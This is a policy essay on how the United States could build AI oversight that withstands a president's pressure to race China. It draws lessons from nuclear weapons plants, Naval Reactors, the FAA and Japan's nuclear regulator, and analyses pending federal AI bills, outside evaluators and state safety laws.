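Hanford, in Washington State, made most of the plutonium for American weapons between 1944 and 1987. In the early years, its operators dissolved used fuel after cooling it only briefly, because the bomb makers wanted plutonium quickly. A longer wait would have let more of the fuel's radioactive iodine decay. The Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project, a later government-funded study, estimated that the site released about 700,000 curies of iodine-131, most of it by the end of 1947; the accident at Three Mile Island released less than 20 curies.

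One of Hanford's releases was deliberate. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, the operators processed fuel that had hardly cooled so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. This experiment, the Green Run, released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131 over nearby farms and towns. Residents found out in 1986, when the Energy Department published old records. Hanford also left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, and officials believe 67 of them have leaked. The clean-up will take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

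Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear bombs from 1952. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and again in 1969. After the second fire, Edward Martell, a chemist at a research centre in nearby Boulder, tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium in it. The AEC replied that most of it came from leaking drums of waste oil, not the fire, so the neighbours learned of a second source of contamination. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the plant for evidence of environmental crime. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

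This record had causes other than self-regulation. Making plutonium is dirtier than running a power reactor, many private companies dumped dangerous waste in the same decades, and in the 1940s scientists knew less about radiation. But secrecy allowed the contamination to continue for years after officials knew about it. Most of the people who uncovered or punished it came from outside the department.

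### A board that can recommend but not order

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 drew attention to a Hanford reactor that also had a graphite core and lacked a modern containment building. Two years later Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the weapons plants. The president appoints its five members, no more than three from one party. Members and staff hold security clearances, can enter the plants and can read classified documents. The board can hold hearings and demand evidence, but it cannot impose fines or close a plant. It makes recommendations to the energy secretary and publishes them, except for any classified parts. The secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. If the danger is severe and immediate, the board can also send its recommendation to the president.

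| | Civilian reactors | Weapons plants since 1988 | Navy reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks safety | The NRC | The Energy Department, with advice from the board | Naval Reactors, the office that develops them |
| Can an outsider stop work? | Yes | Not the board | No |
| Who decides a safety dispute | The commissioners, subject to the courts | The energy secretary, or the president in an emergency | The office's director, in most cases |
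| What the public sees | Licences, hearings and most inspection reports | The board's recommendations and the secretary's replies | Yearly summaries |

Energy secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations, since rejecting one means explaining in public why nuclear safety experts are wrong. The department has found it harder to carry them out. In 1994 the board urged it to stabilise plutonium and used fuel left in tanks, pipes and pools when weapons production stopped. The department agreed, but fell so far behind that the board issued a new recommendation on the same subject in 2000. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake at the Los Alamos laboratory could start a fire and release far more plutonium than the department's guidelines allowed. The department accepted this too, and the laboratory removed flammable material and strengthened the building.

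The board's access to secrets depends on the department's cooperation. In May 2018 the department issued an order that limited which plants the board could oversee and which documents it could read. Because the board could complain openly, Congress heard about the dispute and in December 2019 passed a law guaranteeing the board "prompt and unfettered access". A body with access and a right to publish can therefore do useful work inside a secret military programme, but it needs a legislature willing to defend it. An AI safety board would need the same support to examine models that a defence ministry uses in secret.

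### Why the Navy did better

The AEC's military work also helped create a fleet of nuclear submarines and surface ships. Naval Reactors, an office that belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department, designs the reactors, oversees their construction, trains the crews and enforces its own safety rules. Neither the NRC nor the weapons board has authority over it. By the Navy's account, its ships have completed more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. This record suggests that a government body can sometimes police its own work.

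Part of the explanation is probably that the Navy suffers from its own mistakes. Sailors sleep near the reactor, a submarine that loses power has failed as a weapon, and foreign ports would turn away a fleet that leaked radiation. At Hanford, by contrast, a leaking tank did not reduce plutonium production, and most of the harm fell on neighbours and later generations.

The office is also unusually independent of the commanders who use its ships. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it for more than three decades. Since 1982 the director's normal term has been eight years, long enough to face the results of decisions made early in the term. Its representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters. The office has asked the NRC and the NRC's safety advisers to review new reactor designs, although it does not have to follow their advice.

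The Navy's record is not perfect. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. A burst pipe probably let in seawater, the reactor shut down, and the crew could not restart it in time to save the ship. The Navy does not count this as a reactor accident, but it changed its restart procedures and set up a separate programme to prevent flooding. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors from a training site where people had cheated on reactor exams for years. Much of the reactor programme is secret, so outsiders have to rely largely on the Navy's own account.

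The record is not typical of the armed forces either. In January 1961 a small reactor that the AEC was running for the Army in Idaho exploded and killed all three of its operators.

Few of the conditions for the Navy's success at policing itself apply to AI companies that want to do the same. Naval Reactors does not lose customers when it delays a ship, and its director does not answer to shareholders. Much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people outside the company. The Navy is a better model for a defence ministry governing its own use of AI, if the ministry gave a technical office the power to keep an unsafe system out of service and a director whom impatient commanders could not replace.

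### Aviation and Japan

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had a duty to promote the industry it regulated. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. That October, Congress removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties and made safety its highest priority. But the change was mostly in wording. Congress did not create a new agency, and the legislators who negotiated the final text said they did not intend to change how the FAA worked. The FAA still had to encourage the development of civil aviation.

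The FAA continued to let employees of aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying new planes. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor data caused the planes' software to push their noses down. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request. Boeing had hurried to develop the plane because its European rival, Airbus, was winning orders with a more efficient model. The FAA had lost its formal duty to promote aviation two decades earlier, but it still depended on Boeing's staff and knowledge.

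Japan made a more thorough change. Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry of economy, trade and industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. In September 2012 Japan set up a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry but legally independent. Its rules restricted the return of staff to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

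The new authority was willing to disappoint the industry. No reactor could restart until the authority approved it under stricter standards, and by the end of 2024 only 14 of the 54 that Japan had before the disaster were running again. In November 2024 the authority issued its first refusal, for a reactor at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the site.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority came under more pressure when energy prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. The government wanted to let reactors run for longer than 60 years by not counting the time they had spent shut down. Under the plan, the economy ministry would decide how long a reactor could operate, and the authority would check its condition at least every ten years. The authority's commissioners approved the plan by four votes to one in February 2023. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari,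 said the change did nothing to improve safety. The chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, replied that how long a reactor could run was a question of energy policy, so it wasn't the authority's decision.

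## Designing an AI regulator inside a competing government

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot stop a president from firing the heads of most American regulatory agencies. Congress can still create an AI regulator, but its head will keep the job only as long as the president allows, and the president may care more about beating China than about testing models. How much this matters depends on how Congress writes the law that creates the regulator.

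### Two rulings on the same day

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and wrote that the commissioners' service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection.

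In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to one president, officials who use that power must answer to the president, so that voters know whom to blame. He counted three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and judging their violations in-house, and suing them in court. An AI regulator that wrote testing rules, fined companies and blocked models would have much the same powers.

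The other case, *Trump v. Cook*, concerned the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In August 2025 Trump tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations, which she denies, that she had lied to get better mortgage terms before she joined. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that the justices voted five to four to let her stay while her case continues. They held that a president needs a reason that shows a governor is unfit for the job, and that wanting a more congenial governor isn't enough. Cook should also have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Trump can try again if he follows this procedure, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

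The exception for the Federal Reserve rests largely on history. Early Congresses kept the First and Second Banks of the United States at a distance from the president because people feared political control of money. A similar exception for AI testing would probably fail in a court that relies so heavily on tradition, because no early American institution resembled an AI regulator. The argument for such an exception would be that a president may be tempted to take a quick gain and leave the damage to a successor.

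### What a president can and cannot change

Suppose the best American model fails a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, and a Chinese company releases an equally capable model the same week. The head of the American regulator wants to block the American model. A president who fears losing to China can fire that person and appoint someone who will allow it. The president will rarely need to, because officials who can be fired this way will find out what the White House wants before they decide.

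Firing the head of an agency does not repeal the law, though. If Congress has banned the sale of any model that fails the test, the new head has to obey that ban too. A president gains the most control over the decisions Congress leaves open, such as which models to test, how to read an unclear result and whether to take a company to court. A law gives more protection if it leaves fewer of these decisions to the regulator and lets others act when the regulator does not.

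The Court left some room for independent officials. Paul, Weiss notes that it did not rule on lower-ranking officers or civil servants. Earlier decisions let Congress protect some lower officers with narrow duties from removal, so Congress might be able to protect a chief tester who measured models and reported the results but made no policy. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) adds that bodies belonging to Congress may fall outside the ruling. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions".

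An AI testing office that belonged to Congress could examine models and publish what it found, but it probably could not block a model. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the head of Congress's audit office determine budget cuts that the president then had to make.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried that it handed presidents the broad powers Congress had given to independent agencies. He suggested that courts might now limit such powers. A law that told a regulator to prevent AI catastrophes would be an obvious candidate for such limits, which is another reason to define the regulator's duties precisely.

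### The proposals

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it without him. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

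Anthropic has contributed two more proposals. Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web reported on 16 October that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already there. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its five parts: risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests with a government power to block, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period before companies use a powerful new model to help build the next, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

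| Proposal | Who tests models | How the government stops a model | How a president who wants speed could avoid stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The commerce secretary may suspend development (July text) | Have the secretary find no imminent danger |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Companies need approval before release | Have the regulator approve everything |
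| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary may block a release | Replace the officials who apply the standards |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no licence | The government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Never go to court |
| Amodei's outline | Independent testers, and evaluators inside companies | The government may block unsafe models | Leave the power unused |

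Trump could veto any law that limited him in these ways, and Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says Congress does not yet have the votes to override him. A president near the end of a term might accept limits that would mostly bind a successor, but Trump has shown no sign of doing so.

### Where the regulator sits and who pays for it

The Commerce Department helps American companies sell abroad and also decides which chips they may export, and these jobs can conflict. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then. Commerce agents also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department.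 A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026, the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

Under all three congressional texts, the Commerce Department, which handled these cases, would also regulate frontier models. The same companies and the same president would put pressure on the commerce secretary in both jobs.

The best reason to choose Commerce is that the government's AI testers already work there, at CAISI. But Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was able to change its name from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and a future secretary could close it. A draft bill that Trahan and Obernolte released in June 2026 would have given CAISI a legal basis. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would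 also have directed CAISI's parent agency to help promote American AI standards abroad.

The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July version of the FRONTIER Act creates its regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of the definitions. Because the Under Secretary "shall be appointed by the Secretary", the Senate would not vote on the appointment. It would lose the chance to question a nominee in public about what they would do if the White House asked them to let a model through.

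A separate agency would not have to promote exports. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate regulation from promotion in the same way. Since *Slaughter*, a new agency would have less protection from the president than the nuclear regulator had then. It would still have its own budget, staff whose careers depended on safety work, and a head who could not trade a model's approval for a better deal on chips. But a small new agency would have little influence in disputes with Commerce or the Pentagon, and it would need time to hire people who could test frontier models.

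A president and Congress can also weaken a regulator by cutting its funding. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. A levy on developers at a rate fixed in law would be harder to cut.

The levy need not be large. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the July FRONTIER Act's test for a "very large" developer as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If six companies each spent $10 billion over three years, a levy of 0.5% would raise $300 million, or $100 million a year. The levy should depend on what companies spend, because if they paid only for approvals, the regulator would lose income whenever it refused one.

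### Duties, triggers and waivers

The July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), which only restates the term. In the example of the model that fails a weapons test, a secretary who wanted it released could say that the failure shows a possible danger, not an impending one. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix such problems before a catastrophe is close.

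Congress could remove this choice by requiring the secretary to block any model that fails a given test. If the secretary refused, someone would have to sue, and courts are reluctant to tell the executive branch whom to pursue. In *Slaughter*, Roberts quoted an earlier ruling that lets the executive decide how aggressively to enforce the law.

It is therefore safer to put the duty on the company. If a company may not release a model until the regulator approves it, a regulator that does nothing keeps the model off the market. The MONITOR Act requires this kind of approval. But an official who wants speed can approve everything. To prevent that, the law would have to tie approval to test results and specify who runs the tests.

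An automatic trigger removes even more discretion, because once the law defines which models have to wait, no official has to order the wait. One example is the wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's outline, though an agency could extend it. The president could stop the agency from extending the wait but could not cancel it. Anthropic already makes its own new frontier models wait 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

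The definition is the hard part. A company could release several small improvements, none large enough to start the clock. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing power. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds by rule, with at least 180 days' notice. A president who wanted to free most companies from the law could therefore have done so without Congress. It would be safer to let the regulator tighten the thresholds and leave any loosening to Congress, although companies would need some protection against a regulator that set the thresholds unreasonably low.

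Anthropic's June framework starts lower, at 10^25 operations, and applies only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wants yearly reviews and, eventually, thresholds based on what a model can do.

Only the SAFE AI draft would give officials direct power over the pace of development. CAISI could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But CAISI would not have to use the power, and a president who wanted to beat other countries could tell it not to. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue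 emergency orders almost immediately.

Strict duties need an exception for national security, because a president who believes following a rule would lose a war will probably ignore it. The law can still make the exception hard to use. It could allow only the president to grant a waiver, and require each waiver to be in writing, name a single model, last for a fixed time, and be explained to Congress. The Clean Air Act has an exemption that only the president can grant, and Roosevelt's wartime procedure for antitrust cases required the attorney general to publish each postponement.

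If the commerce secretary could grant waivers, few people might hear of them. A presidential waiver fits the reasoning in *Slaughter*, since voters would know whom to blame. This safeguard would fail if the president renewed every waiver and Congress did not object, which is likely whenever most members share the president's fear of losing.

### Publication and lawsuits

A president can fire an official for blocking a model, but will lose more votes by doing so if the public knows that the model failed its test. Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks no later than its release. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) says developers could remove material to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention measures, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A failed test on biological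 weapons would fall under at least one of these exceptions, so a developer could leave it out. Congress could require developers to publish the type of test and the result, while keeping the questions and answers secret, and to give the full report to a few members of Congress.

The same summary describes a stronger protection. Companies that broke the reporting rules would owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, and state attorneys general who had signed up to receive reports could sue to collect the money. The president cannot fire state attorneys general. In November 2026 Democrats won five more of these offices, in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Some attorneys general might sue mainly for political reasons, but those reasons also give them a motive to act when a president's own officials won't.

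The penalty is small for these companies. A violation that lasted 90 days would cost at most $90 million, or 1.8% of $5 billion in revenue. The states' power to collect these penalties would not let them order the commerce secretary to suspend a dangerous model.

People harmed by a model can also sue without waiting for a regulator. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Amodei wants companies to pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, but he says, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that obeying an AI safety law should not protect them from such claims. Either rule would give companies a reason to be careful whatever the White House wanted. Lawsuits are a poor defence against the largest disasters, though, because victims can sue only afterwards and no company could pay for the damage.

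### Licensed verifiers

Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, private organisations would test models and check companies' safety work. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors call them independent verification organisations. In the July version, the Under Secretary would license them, and the largest developers would have to use them. Fathom argues that a competitive market of verifiers can improve its methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law, and that the government can take away a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable.

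A president can't fire a private verifier, and an unfavourable report from one would be awkward to ignore. But the Under Secretary who licenses verifiers can also revoke their licences, and the president can put pressure on the Under Secretary. Verifiers would be better protected from that pressure if the law required the Under Secretary to publish reasons for revoking a licence and let verifiers appeal to a court.

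The White House has considered something similar. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Bloomberg reported in July that the White House might set up a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private body, funded by stockbrokers, that writes and enforces rules for them under a government agency's supervision. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has now given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

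Verifiers can find a problem but cannot make a company fix it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI work at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that her argument draws on the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. This is also the main weakness of the revised FRONTIER Act, which has verifiers but no binding federal safety standards for them to apply.

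### Evaluators inside the companies

A verifier who sees only a finished model misses much of the danger, because companies use their strongest models internally long before they sell them. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore begun to let outsiders work inside their companies.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit testing group, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

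thezvi welcomes both arrangements but doubts that the evaluators really have the access of an employee, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI's right to ask for delays could also matter, since a warning that appears a month after a model's release comes too late to stop it.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot make them leave. No federal law gives METR such a right, so an AI company that fell behind a rival could decide that METR's staff were slowing it down and make them leave.

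The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. Companies could not choose friendlier evaluators. But a president who wanted faster AI development could reassign the evaluators or tell their managers to keep their findings quiet. METR, an outside evaluator, does not answer to the White House, but it depends on the companies for access. A law could require both kinds of evaluator and let each publish separately, so that hiding a failed test would require silencing two groups that answer to different people.

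### Who checks the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, criticized Amodei's outline most directly. According to Freedom Bunker, he said that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave but none on ensuring good conduct by the officials who could shut it down.

The criticism of the outline is fair, though Amodei had raised the problem earlier. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted to limit the government's power to block models to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asked for protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

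Under a licensing law, an administration with a grudge against an AI company could delay that company's next approval. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Pentagon. *Slaughter* makes such abuse easier, because a president can replace any regulator who refuses to take part.

Measures that stop a president from forcing approval of a model also make it harder to block one unfairly. If approval depends on a published test, officials cannot easily fail a company because they dislike its chief executive. Courts can help too, but the leaked Anthropic bill relied on them too heavily. The government would have had to prove an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model, and in a fast-moving emergency a judge might rule too late.

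A better compromise would let the regulator stop a release for 30 days on its own authority, then require it to prove its case. Companies would still have limited protection if judges defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case.

Le Pogam also thinks the rules would help large companies, because only they can afford large legal teams. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar schemes, so the suspicion is reasonable. But a start-up with little revenue would not have had to hire a verifier under the July version. Large companies' influence over the standards is harder to limit, because they employ most of the people who understand frontier models. A law can reduce that influence by requiring officials to publish the companies' comments on draft standards and by giving the regulator money to hire its own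 experts.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under Anthropic's June framework, each developer would hire its own independent evaluator. That gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year. The problem would be worse in AI than in accounting, since only a handful of companies build frontier models and losing one client might ruin an evaluator. Fathom answers that the government can revoke a careless evaluator's licence. That works well if mistakes are discovered quickly, but an evaluator could approve dangerous models for years before one caused a disaster.

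An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better answer. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. Researchers and the state regulator changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much less likely to report that a factory was within the limit when it was not, and the factories cut their pollution.

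An AI regulator could copy most of this. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign each one a verifier, and government testers would repeat some of the tests. The July FRONTIER Act left the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary and required verifiers to disclose their funding. The public would then know who paid a verifier, but the verifier could still fear losing the client.

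Deciding whether a model is safe is also much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so rechecks would catch fewer bad AI audits. The regulator would have few verifiers to choose from, and one of them, METR, already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

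## Rules made outside the competing national government

A president can fire the head of a federal AI regulator, but not the governor of California, a judge in San Francisco or an official in Brussels. Some people therefore want AI rules to come from bodies that are not trying to beat China: American states, courts, other countries, or the companies acting together. All of these can restrain AI companies when the federal government does not want to, but the federal government can also obstruct them.

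### What three states require

American states have no armies or foreign policy, so few people would blame a governor if China took the lead in AI. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois followed with a similar law in July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws cover models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

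These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control.

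| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Outside audits | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

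*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 lets AI companies design their own precautions because they know the most about their models, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. A developer does not need the state's permission to release a model.

Stricter proposals have failed. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluations and that legislators added the same requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but removed it from the final versions of both bills. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 also lost its liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. The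 companies can still influence state legislators, even if those legislators don't worry much about China.

California also has money at stake. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the boom helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California still sued OpenAI in November, but it is not a neutral regulator because it depends financially on the industry.

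The three state laws matter outside those states too. State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. But the laws' definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so they do little to restrict the Pentagon's use of the same models.

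### Washington's attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (pre-emption). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

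The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that existing federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

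The task force's first target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and health care. Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) quotes a press release in which the department said that success in "the AI race" depended on removing barriers. The department's legal argument was that the law forced companies to discriminate by race and sex, which had nothing to do with China. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. Legislators were already trying to amend the law, so the lawsuit may only have hurried them.

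In Utah, the White House did not need a lawsuit to stop a state AI bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed the bill, which was much like SB 53, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later unseated a Republican state senator in a primary, with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

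Only Congress can settle by statute whether states may regulate AI companies. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years, unless Congress extended the ban. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would become federal ones (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In reply, 203 legislators from 42 states warned that the industry would use the ban to challenge state laws in court.

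The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have barred new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's November revision replaces this ban with a federal minimum that states may exceed. Trahan has not yet published the full text, and it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one.

### The case for one national law

People can support pre-emption without wanting weak rules. Companies sell the same model in every state, and a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. Voters in Ohio have no say over a California law, though it may determine which models they can use. Defence and foreign policy belong to the federal government, and a state that delayed a model could affect both without being accountable for the result. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*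 that even Fiefia would leave the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Conflicting laws also cost money. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can use to do it. Small companies are least able to handle these conflicts. CCIA counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI. In Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court*, a lobbyist for the trade group TechNet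 says companies can't keep up with global competition while state rules keep diverging.

These are good reasons for Congress to replace state laws with a federal law, but not to ban state laws and put nothing in their place. On frontier safety, companies face few conflicting rules, because three states have passed nearly the same law, and its heaviest duties apply to only a few rich companies. All three laws also let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, although Illinois requires that standard to include audits as strict as its own. Congress could therefore give companies a single set of rules by passing a law at least as strict as the state laws.

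A federal law that overrides state laws also depends more on the president, because no state can step in if federal officials fail to enforce it. A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, avoids this danger but leaves companies with more than one set of rules.

### Lawsuits

Liability gives AI companies a reason to be careful even when the White House wants them to move fast. A judge can decide who should pay for harm without considering how far ahead China is.

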